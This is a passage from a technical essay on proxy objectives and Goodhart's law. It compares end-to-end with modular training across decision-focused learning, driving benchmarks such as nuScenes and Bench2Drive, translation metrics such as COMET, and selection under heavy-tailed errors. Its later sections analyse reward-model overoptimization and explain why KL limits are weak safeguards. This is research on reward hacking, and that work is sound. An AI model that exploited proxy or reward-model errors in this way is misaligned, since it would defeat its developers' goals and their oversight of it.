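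Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of both results in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution, and misspecified otherwise.

- If the model is well specified, regret goes to zero under both methods. After multiplication by n, its distribution approaches a limit, and the limit for separate training is at least as good at every level. For any threshold, the chance of exceeding it is no higher than under end-to-end training.
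- If the model is misspecified, the regret of each method settles at a constant. The constant for end-to-end training is never higher than the one for separate training, and it can be lower.

The proofs assume a known cost function, independent observations from one distribution, and a unique best setting of the parameters. The well-specified result also requires the expected cost and the best decision to vary smoothly, and training to come very close to the best fit. It applies to large samples and does not cover the two routes, because the decision there jumps. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite Hu, Kallus and Mao, who found that, for linear costs, separate training can converge much faster when the model is well specified.

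The first result holds because maximum likelihood uses all the information in the data about the distribution. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no standard estimator can have lower variance in large samples. End-to-end training discards information because it uses the data only through its effect on cost. So a component target can differ from the final objective without causing harm, and here training on likelihood leads to a better L than training on L itself.

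When the model is misspecified, the discarded information can lead to worse decisions. Liu gives the example of choosing between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and another whose cost depends on a condition x, such as the weather. The second route's cost is a curved function of x, but the predictor is linear. The line with the smallest squared error puts the switch between routes at x = 4 instead of near x = 1. Another line fits the data worse overall but puts the switch in the right place. Minimizing squared error makes the predictor fit costs far from the switch, where the right choice is already obvious.

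*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a related pattern in transport planning experiments. All the predictors were linear, and the experiments made the true costs steadily less linear. One method trained with the same cautious decision rule that the finished system would use, while another applied that rule only after training. They performed about equally when the true costs were linear. When the costs were curved, the first method led to decisions with lower costs, even though the second predicted costs more accurately. Both methods trained on decisions, so this is evidence for using the right L, but it doesn't show how either method compares with separate training.

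### When the model is nearly right

Taken literally, the 2023 result reverses if a model is wrong by any amount. That is little help in practice, since every model is slightly wrong and every dataset is finite. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how the comparison changes with the degree of misspecification.

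The shop again shows the idea. Let d be the gap between the mean and the median of demand, and let e be the sampling error in the average. The regret of separate training is roughly proportional to

(d + e)² = d² + 2de + e²

As n grows, the first term does not shrink, the second shrinks like 1/√n, and the third shrinks like 1/n. End-to-end training estimates the median directly, so it has only the third term, though with a larger sampling error. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call a "universal double benefit". They show that end-to-end training is at least as good on the first two terms for any model, so separate training can do better only on the third.

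If demand is close to normal, separate training has the lower average regret until the number of days of data, n, reaches about 0.57σ²/d², where σ is the standard deviation of demand and d is the difference between its mean and median. That is 57 days if d is a tenth of σ and about 1,400 days if d is a fiftieth of σ. In the 2025 analysis, separate training has a small advantage, and when the model is slightly wrong, the advantage is mainly that extremely large regrets are less common.

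A developer can look for the crossover by training both versions on a quarter, a half and all of the data, then plotting regret on new cases. If regret levels off at a higher value with separate training than with end-to-end training, the model is probably misspecified. A more flexible predictor may then be an easier remedy than end-to-end training. For instance, the shop could switch to a skewed distribution, which would make maximum likelihood the better method again.

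### Mixing prediction loss back in

These theorems assume that training finds nearly the best parameters, which is difficult when regret is flat in most places. One response is to keep the prediction loss as a guide, which makes the method partly joint training. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, compared this with using either loss alone. The table gives regret as a share of the worst case, so lower is better:

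| Problem | Prediction loss only | Decision loss only | Best of five fixed mixes | Guided method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing items of equal weight | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Choosing items of unequal weight | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Placing advertisements | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.102 |
| Placing advertisements, with 500 fake targets | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.338 | 0.278 |
| Choosing investments | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.504 |

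Simply adding the two losses can work poorly. In the advertising problem, their gradients often pointed in conflicting directions, and the prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger. The guided method scales both gradients to length 1 before combining them:

update direction = α × (prediction direction) + (decision direction)

With α = 1, the update lies halfway between the two. In another version, α falls toward zero around the 50th pass through the data, so that the decision loss increasingly determines the update. The two versions performed almost equally well, and the table shows the one with α = 1.

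The evidence is strongest for the advertising problem with fake targets, where guidance lowered regret from 0.387 to 0.278. Results for the item problems varied widely between runs. With equal weights, the reported spread was about 0.3 for both single-loss methods, far more than the difference between them. These spreads are probably standard deviations, although Jeon and colleagues label them standard errors, because standard errors cannot be that large with ten runs on a scale from 0 to 1. The investment results hardly differ between methods, and prediction loss alone did about as well as decision loss alone. The column of fixed mixes slightly overstates their performance because it shows the best of five mixes, chosen after testing.

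The prediction loss helped the search reach a better value of L. It did not compensate for anything missing from L, because the cost function was correct throughout.

### Failures of joint optimization

Training all components together can also fail to find a solution. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) stacked small neural networks that each had to reproduce their input, one of ten symbols, after passing it through only four internal units. A single network learned this easily. Training time rose roughly tenfold with each network added. With five networks, 8 of 10 runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

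He then put the same small networks on top of a standard handwritten-digit recognizer that reached about 99.3% accuracy alone. With two networks added, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognize all ten digits. With four, the system learned nothing. An untrained component scrambles the information going forward and the training signal coming back, so no component gets a useful signal until the others work.

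His third experiment is closer to a modern agent. A simulated robot had to plan five moves using one component that predicted the results of moves and another that chose the moves. Training the two together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot settled on turning in place, which avoided penalties. Each component learned reliably when trained alone, and training the predictor first on random moves solved the problem.

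Glasmachers acknowledged that his examples were contrived, and the tenfold figure is a poor guide to current systems. His stacked networks lacked the shortcut connections, now standard in large models, that let the training signal bypass layers. Developers also commonly start with trained components, much as he recommended. For example, the question-answering system of Chen and colleagues improved when its components were trained jointly after being trained separately. The robot's difficulty is harder to fix, because the predictor could learn only about moves that the other component tried.

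End-to-end training may also need more examples than step-by-step training. Two recent theoretical papers study models that apply one learned rule T times, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. The training examples include every intermediate result in step-by-step training, but only the final answer in end-to-end training. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that the number of examples needed for end-to-end training grows at most in proportion to T, and that for some families of rules it grows that fast. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number needed for step-by-step training need not grow with T, provided the family of rules is limited in a standard technical sense.

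According to *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026), end-to-end training needs at most about 4,000 times as many examples to reach a 10% error rate on a ten-step task as step-by-step training needs to reach 0.4%. This upper bound is far too loose for planning a project. Computing time is a separate obstacle. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) reports that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, learning from final answers can be computationally hard for simple rules even when learning each step is easy.

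These comparisons assume correct intermediate results, which a badly chosen component target would not supply. There are also exceptions where end-to-end training does better. The 2025 theory paper constructs a family of rules that are hard to learn one step at a time but all give the same answer after two steps, so an end-to-end learner needs no examples to get that answer right.

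## Testing whether the final objective tracks the goal

The theorems on decision-focused learning assume that the final objective L is correct. For most systems nobody knows that in advance, so a developer should check whether L tracks the goal V before optimizing it hard. Three tests help:

- Blind baseline: train a simple system without information that the task plainly requires, and score it on L. A good score means that L can be high without the ability in question. A bad score rules out only the shortcuts that this baseline could take.
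- Independent measure: score the system on something that played no part in training it or in choosing its outputs. If L rises and the other measure doesn't, the gain on L is suspect. If both rise, the two measures may still share the same errors.
- Interactive trial: let the system act, and make it deal with the results. This shows whether small errors build up and whether the system can recover from them. The trial is only as good as its realism, and its final score is another proxy.

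Research on self-driving cars has used the blind baseline and the interactive trial. The best evidence on independent measures comes from machine translation.

### How UniAD learned to plan

The NVIDIA network of 2016 went straight from camera images to steering. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, judged that design inadequate for safety and interpretability in busy cities. Their system, UniAD, keeps separate components but connects them in one network and organizes them around the planner:

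1. An encoder turns the images from several cameras into a grid of features seen from above.
2. A tracking component follows other road users, and a mapping component finds lanes, dividers and crossings.
3. A motion component predicts several possible paths for each road user. An occupancy component predicts which patches of ground will be taken.
4. The planner receives a command (left, right or straight on) and outputs the car's own positions over the next few seconds.

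The components communicate through queries. Each query is a list of numbers that represents one thing, such as a pedestrian or a lane. It can carry more information than the finished box around a pedestrian, which might be all that a traditional pipeline passes on. The training signal can also flow back through the query from the planner. One query represents the car itself and interacts with the others before it reaches the planner.

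Hu and colleagues trained UniAD's perception components first and then the whole network. They kept the targets for tracking, mapping, motion and occupancy, so UniAD is an example of partly joint training. When the system runs, an optimizer that is not used in training also shifts each planned path away from areas that the occupancy component predicts will be occupied.

Hu and colleagues tested UniAD on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each, recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. The planner receives the recorded images and predicts where the car will go. Its main score is the distance from where the human driver actually went:

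error at time t = √((x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²)

Here (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) is the predicted position and (xₜ, yₜ) the recorded one. Researchers usually average the errors at one, two and three seconds. A second score, the collision rate, measures how often a car-sized box on the predicted path overlaps another road user. Researchers call this kind of testing open-loop evaluation because the prediction never moves the car. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) pointed out that Hu and colleagues had not shown UniAD could drive in an interactive test.

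### A baseline without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a blind baseline called AD-MLP. It is a small network with no camera or lidar (laser scanner) input. It receives 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its current velocity and acceleration, and the command. The comparison includes VAD, another end-to-end system from 2023:

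| System | Sees the road | Average distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| AD-MLP | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

The gap between AD-MLP and UniAD is smaller than the published figures suggest. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) explains that UniAD's three-second figure was the error at that moment, while VAD's was the average of all errors up to that moment, which is lower. Zhai and colleagues used the VAD method for AD-MLP but copied UniAD's published figure. Calculated the VAD way, UniAD's error is 0.69 m, which is still higher than that of AD-MLP, the blind baseline.

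AD-MLP does well mainly because most of the recorded driving is simple. On a straight road, a car that keeps its speed and direction will end up close to where the human driver did. The command also contains information about the path that the system has to predict, because it is "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than two meters to that side within the next three seconds. Without the command, AD-MLP's distance rose to 0.35 m.

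The collision rate was also inconclusive. AD-MLP and VAD differed by two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check also used a grid of half-meter squares, so coarse that it counted about 2% of the human driver's own paths as crashes.

Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road. Their result shows that a system can score well on nuScenes without seeing anything, but it doesn't show whether the systems with cameras used their cameras.

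Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, investigated that by tampering with the inputs of a trained VAD. They also measured how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road:

| Change to VAD's inputs | Average distance from human path | Paths crossing a curb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
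| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 2.83% |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its planned paths were only 9 cm worse on average. This and the speed results indicate that VAD had learned to plan mostly from the car's own motion. The speed results are weaker evidence, since any planner with a wrong speed reading will misjudge how far the car will travel. Li and colleagues attribute VAD's reliance on motion partly to the data, 73.9% of which was straight driving.

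The systems ranked differently on curb crossings than on distance error. Li and colleagues rebuilt the blind baseline without the past positions, because a human driver had produced those. The rebuilt baseline had a lower distance error than a version of UniAD that also used speed (0.35 m against 0.46 m) and tied with it on collisions, but it crossed curbs almost twice as often (2.93% against 1.59%).

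The same measure revealed a Goodhart effect in UniAD's extra optimizer. Turning the optimizer on reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised curb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The optimizer had a term for staying clear of other road users but none for staying on the road. Curb crossings would also be a poor target on their own. VAD got its best curb score when its speed reading was zero, because it then planned to barely move.

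Li and colleagues also trained their own simple planner with and without a component target for mapping. The mapping target worsened the distance from 0.55 m to 0.96 m but cut curb crossings from 4.26% to 2.60%. On turns, it also cut collisions from 2.25% to 0.78%. A developer who judged by distance alone would have dropped the mapping target despite these improvements.

### Letting the system drive

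*Bench2Drive* (Jia et al., 2024) tests driving systems in CARLA, a simulator that responds to how the system controls the car. The test has 220 short routes, each with one dangerous situation. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, and the success rate is the share of routes that the system completes properly.

The table adds later results from *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). The distances come from recorded driving in the same simulator. ReAL-AD is a newer system that includes a language model.

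| System | Average distance from recorded path | Driving score (out of 100) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (blind) | 3.64 m | 18.05 | 0% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 42.35 | 15.00% |
| ReAL-AD | 0.87 m | 40.76 | 10.93% |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 45.81 | 16.36% |

AD-MLP completed no routes. It also had by far the largest distance from the recorded path, so even a replayed test would have revealed its poor driving if the recorded driving had been as varied as it was here. Distance predicted route completion less well for the systems with cameras. In Jia and colleagues' original results, DriveAdapter was further from the recorded path than UniAD (1.01 m against 0.73 m) but completed 30.71% of the routes, compared with UniAD's 9.54%. The reversal between VAD and ReAL-AD is weaker evidence, because it rests on a 4 cm difference in distance and nine routes.

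Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give four reasons why replayed and interactive tests disagree.

A replayed test puts the car back on the human's path before every prediction, so errors don't build up from one prediction to the next. Suppose a planner drifts 10 cm to the right each second. A three-second prediction ends only 30 cm off, which scores well. In an interactive trial the drift continues, and after 20 seconds the car is two meters off course, in a position that its training data may never have included.

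Measuring error as distance from the human driver's trajectory also penalizes safe alternatives. Suppose the driver passed a parked van with 0.4 m to spare. A plan that runs 0.5 m closer has an error of only 0.5 m, but it hits the van. A plan that slows down and waits behind the van is safe, but might have an error of 3 m.

Replayed traffic also can't react, so if the planner cuts in front of another car, that car stays on its recorded path. The distance metric includes no penalty for breaking traffic rules.

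The last reason is a weakness of interactive trials, whose results depend on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking, on the simulator's physics, and on chance. A good planner with a poor controller can therefore get a bad score.

### The case for replayed tests

Replayed tests use real images and traffic, which simulators still imitate imperfectly, and they are fast enough for developers to try many ideas. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* argues that open-loop evaluation is not meaningless. It attributes the problem to the test data, since 5,309 of the 6,019 nuScenes test samples have the command to go straight. The scores still separated the systems on turns. UniAD's average distance was 0.98 m going straight and 1.48 m on left turns, while the paper's own system, UAD, had 0.84 m and 1.39 m. UAD also did much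 better than VAD in CARLA, with a driving score of 71.63 against 30.31 on long routes, so the two kinds of test agreed in that case.

This is a good argument for testing on more turns, but it does not show that distance measures driving quality, because a score can separate systems and still rank them in the wrong order. The collision rates for turns are also based on very few cases. On left turns, UniAD's rate was 0.55% and UAD's was 0.22%, a difference of about one sample out of 301.

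As of 2026, researchers use both distance measures and interactive tests. *CLEAR* (2026), which trains driving systems by reinforcement learning in simulation, still lists nuScenes distances alongside interactive results. Guan and colleagues consider distance alone limited evidence of safe driving. They see more value in tests such as NAVSIM, which checks planned paths for safety, progress and comfort against recorded traffic that does not react. NAVSIM-style scores predict interactive results better than distance does, though they still rank some systems in the wrong order. Guan and colleagues recommend at least one test on real recordings and one interactive trial, reporting the results in separate columns and naming no overall winner.

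Interactive trials need the same scrutiny as any other proxy. The collision-aware system of 2026 reached a driving score of 86.97 and completed 71.97% of the Bench2Drive routes. But *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* notes that systems train in the same simulated towns that the benchmark uses. Success on the benchmark is therefore evidence about driving in familiar places, and only weak evidence about driving in a new city.

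### A flawed metric or a flawed training loss

Distance from the human driver's path has been used both as a test score and as a training loss, and the fix for a flaw depends on the role. If only the test score is flawed, the trained system may be fine, but developers could choose the wrong system, and a better test is enough to fix that. If the training loss is flawed, a better test will reveal the bad driving, but improving it requires retraining with a better loss.

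A developer can separate flaws in the test metric from flaws in the training loss by changing one at a time. Testing the same trained system with a new metric shows what the old metric missed, as the curb measure did. To measure how much harm the old loss was doing, the developer can retrain with a different loss and compare the two systems on a trusted test.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes close to the second experiment. Its method scores possible speeds instead of training the planner to copy the speed in the demonstrations. On Bench2Drive, this raised UniAD's driving score by 28.5 points and VAD's by 32.7, bringing both to about 75. This is strong evidence that copying had limited their scores, although the method changes the planning component as well as the loss. According to the paper, copying was a problem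 because the demonstrations came from an automated driver that chose inconsistent speeds in similar-looking scenes.

The same method lowered the score of TFv6, a stronger system that had learned from a different automated driver, from 94.70 to 92.30. Whether copying is a good loss may therefore depend on how consistent the demonstrations are, so the developer has to test the loss and the data together.

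### Independent measures in machine translation

Translation developers can measure quality with BLEU, the word-overlap score from the speech translation experiments. Many now prefer learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Because COMET measures quality better, developers have also begun using it to improve translations, and it is then no longer an independent measure.

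The most direct use is to choose among several outputs. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system samples n translations of a sentence and compares each one with the others, which stand in for human translations:

score(y) = average of M(y, y′) over the sampled translations y′

When a system outputs the translation that a learned metric M scores highest, M tends to overestimate that translation's quality. Other learned metrics often overestimate it too, because they have similar designs and were trained on similar ratings.

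Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. They had a translation model produce 20 candidates for each sentence and compared the selected translations with the model's ordinary output. These are the results from English to Chinese. XCOMET is a close relative of COMET, BLEURT is another learned metric, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters:

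| Translation used | COMET | XCOMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 87.22 | 87.27 | 72.89 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| Best according to COMET | 88.38 | 87.95 | 72.55 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| Best according to BLEURT | 87.06 | 87.61 | 74.33 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

A COMET gain of this size normally means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but here BLEU and chrF fell by about four points. XCOMET rose regardless of which learned metric was used for selection, so a developer who selected with BLEURT and checked with XCOMET would have seen an improvement that appeared to be independently confirmed.

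The fall in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because BLEU also penalizes good translations with unusual wording. Settling the question requires human judgments. At WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition, a system that chose its outputs with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human judges.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) ran a more direct test in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro and had raters mark errors in the translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The raters generally found translations chosen with a single learned metric no better than ordinary output. In four cases they found the chosen translations significantly worse, while other learned metrics scored them as significantly better.

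In one Chinese passage, a seller says an order has not been sent yet but can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics chose a fluent but wrong translation that said the item was out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection favors fluency over accuracy, partly because some metrics compare candidates only with each other, not with the original text. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen this way, but ordinary output may since have become so fluent that there is little left to gain. Only one person rated each passage, so the individual comparisons are less certain than the overall pattern.

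Metrics can also influence training. Pombal and colleagues trained versions of a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by one of three learned metrics. Filtering with the CometKiwi metric raised COMET from 76.78 to 79.28 and BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16. The improvement looks real, since BLEU had no role in the filtering and shares little with CometKiwi. But each filtering metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so these scores could not be used to determine which filter was best. Training directly on a metric can do more damage. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models optimized for BLEURT produced absurd translations that scored highly.

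### Correcting for metric interference

One remedy is to use many metrics at once to choose translations. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates on each metric and picked the one with the best average rank. In the seller example, the out-of-stock version scored low on other metrics, so the combination did not select it. Overall, raters judged translations chosen by the best combination significantly better than ordinary output. The drawback is that using more metrics to choose translations leaves fewer to check them with.

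Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the score instead. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to choose. It then replaces the tested system's COMET score with the prediction, which will be lower if COMET is unusually high and the other metrics are not.

They tested this on the WMT24 system that used COMET, by measuring how well each metric agreed with people when comparing that system with its rivals. Perfect agreement is 1:

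| Metric | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made almost no difference across all rivals and only a small difference among the strongest. Switching to another learned metric was slightly worse than keeping COMET, even though COMET had chosen the translations. A later variant of MintAdjust reached 0.8656 across all rivals, but it was the best of many that Pombal and colleagues tried on the same data, so its advantage may not carry over to a new competition.

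Human ratings of a fresh sample are therefore still the safest check on a system that has used learned metrics. Kovacs and colleagues suggest training new metrics on human ratings of translations that a metric has selected. They warn that this would be expensive, and that such a metric might work only for the translation model and selection method that produced its training data.

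## How optimization strength and search space affect the outcome

When Kovacs and colleagues used a learned metric to pick the best of 128 translations, the metric's score rose but human ratings mostly did not. Part of such a shortfall can be calculated from the number of candidates and the size of the metric's errors. The same calculation can test the stronger claim in the objection to end-to-end training, that searching over the whole system exploits the objective's faults more thoroughly than training its parts separately.

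### Selecting the highest score

Let U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is the proxy's error. All three use the same scale and average zero across the systems that a search could pick. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_V² and σ_X². Systems that score u then have an average goal value of

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to describe the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. A lead in the score comes partly from real quality and partly from favorable error, in proportion to their variances.

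Now a developer scores N independent systems and keeps the one with the highest U. Let m be the average size of the largest of N standard normal values, and let s = √(σ_V² + σ_X²). On average, the chosen system has

U = m × s,  V = m × σ_V²/s  and  X = m × σ_X²/s

U and V are both zero for the average system, so X is also the proxy gap. The value of m is 1.54 for 10 systems, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. For large N, m is close to √(2 ln N), so it grows very slowly.

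A system with three components and ten options for each has 1,000 possible combinations. V and X each have a variance of 1 across these combinations. Suppose first that the effect of each component depends entirely on the other two, so every combination has its own independent V and X. Joint search scores all 1,000 combinations. A developer who starts from a default and tunes one component at a time, keeping the best system so far, scores only 28 (10 for the first component and 9 new ones for each of the others).

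Now suppose that the components' contributions add up, and each accounts for a third of the variance. The best system then combines the best option for each component. Separate selection finds it by taking the highest-scoring option in each group of ten, and joint selection on the same scores picks the same system.

| How components combine | Method | U | V | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination independent | One component at a time | 2.85 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
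| Every combination independent | Joint | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Contributions add up | Separate or joint | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

Both cases have 1,000 combinations, but joint search reaches further only when the components interact. In that case, the gap widens from 1.42 to 2.29, but the goal still improves. The reply is therefore right that the gap widens in this example, but wrong that this causes harm.

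The result can change if components interact more in V than in X, or the reverse. Suppose the components' contributions to V add up, but each combination has its own independent error. A developer can average each option's score over the 100 combinations that contain it, which cancels most of the error. Choosing the option with the highest average for each component gives a V of about 2.63, compared with a maximum of about 2.67. Joint selection takes the combination with the highest U, but much of that score usually comes from error. It therefore raises the score while lowering V. If instead the errors add up and V depends on the combination, joint selection gives the higher V, because the averages consist mostly of error.

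These comparisons give both methods the same scores, but a real switch to end-to-end training also changes the proxy. If the components' contributions simply add together, but the component targets have three times the error variance of the final objective, separate selection reaches a V of 1.33, compared with 1.88 for joint selection. All of that gain comes from the better proxy, and none from searching combinations jointly.

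### Heavy-tailed errors

The goal kept improving in the first example partly because extreme errors are rare under a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose a system scores 20, and the score is the sum of its true value V and an error X. If V and X are both standard normal, each is most likely about 10, because a single value of 20 is far rarer than two values of 10. Suppose instead that V is still normal but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. An error above 20 is then only eight times rarer than an error above 10, while the chance of a V above 10 is about 1 in 10²³, so the score of 20 almost certainly comes from a system with an ordinary V and an error near 20.

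Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If V and the error X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as the score required for selection rises, the average V of the selected systems approaches the average without selection. If X instead has very light tails, as normal errors do, and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit.

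El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how the average goal value changes as selection gets stronger. They distributed the goal evenly between 0 and 1 and gave the errors a standard deviation 1/256 of the goal's. With exponentially distributed errors, the average goal value rose to just below 1 and stayed there. With errors that followed a power law, such as 1/x³, it rose at first, then dropped sharply back toward 0.5, the average without selection.

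They also give a rough rule for how selective a developer can safely be when errors have such tails. If the correlation between the proxy and the goal is ρ, selecting a fraction of the candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the rule allows keeping no fewer than the top 49%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for many cases. There is no such limit when errors are normal, and when the goal followed a power law with a thinner tail than the errors, the decline began only around the top one in four million.

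Heavy tails also make KL divergence a poor guide to how much damage an optimizer can do. Suppose errors again exceed x with probability 1/x³. A model that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, instead of one in a billion, raises the average error by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Producing errors above a million in one output per 100,000 raises the average by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with the same variance, that increase would require 150 nats. A KL limit alone is therefore a weak safeguard against heavy-tailed errors.

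The limited evidence on reward models is reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests that its errors also had light tails. An automated search for extreme scores found a text that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats, and doing so would have raised the average score by about 0.02. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and two models are a small sample.

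For other final objectives, the possible error depends on the scale. F1 runs from 0 to 1, so if the goal uses the same scale, the error cannot exceed 1, but profit has no such limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a stock-trading system's reward is clipped, the reward no longer reflects the size of very large gains or losses, which creates a new mismatch with the goal.

### Errors that depend on quality

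A score with a fixed range can still mislead if its errors are largest for bad outputs. In the invented question-answering example, the program that guessed names had the lowest V, but the final objective gave it too high a score. Most of the results on tails assume that V and X are independent, which rules out errors that depend on V in this way.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. They first let V and X be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold u, the average goal value of systems that score above it is approximately

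E[V | U > u] ≈ u × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If a = 4 and b = 1, the goal rises by 0.80 for each unit increase in the threshold when c = 0. When c = 1, it rises by only 0.71, because good systems tend to be overrated and error makes up more of the score. When c = −1, it rises by 1.00, because good systems tend to be underrated and so need a higher V to reach the threshold.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the proxy shrinks toward zero among the top-scoring systems. Their result assumes that V varies more than X, but the formula implies a simpler condition. Since a + c is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, a jointly normal proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful, however hard a developer selects on it. A reversal requires the relationship between the proxy and the goal to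 change as selection gets stronger.

In another case, the goal, V, averages 1 and follows an exponential distribution, and systems with a lower V tend to have larger errors. When the smallest possible error is 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x², selecting systems that score above 10 lowers the average V to about 0.01. If the chance is 1/x³, a lighter tail, the average V falls further, to about 0.001, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence that a system has a low V. Developers therefore can't judge the danger from the tail of the errors alone.

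El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case. For every value of the goal, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so a routine check for bias would not detect a problem. But the error's tail gets heavier as the goal value falls, and increasingly strict selection drives the average goal value toward minus infinity.

Light-tailed error does not guarantee progress either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from that middle range. Kwa and colleagues say the average V approaches 0 as the score rises. It should approach 1, because a higher V within the range still makes a high score more likely, but they are right that V stops improving.

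A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such dependence could arise in a product. A recommender learns from what a user asks for, and the user's requests drift toward what the recommender has already shown. The developers' test underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the recommender, the test's estimate of user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with the true figure. The version with the best test score reached 61,099 on the test, but its true score was 986. The best available version had a true score of 56,539. The model of the user is very crude, but the example shows that a high correlation across ordinary candidates can be a poor guide to the quality of the top one.

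### The reward-model curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a developer could optimize against a learned reward model before quality fell. Human ratings would have cost too much for so many measurements, so the team replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and used its "gold" score as V. They labeled pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons.

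They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

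Here α describes the early gain and β the decline. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and by 25 nats the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data generally gave better gold scores.

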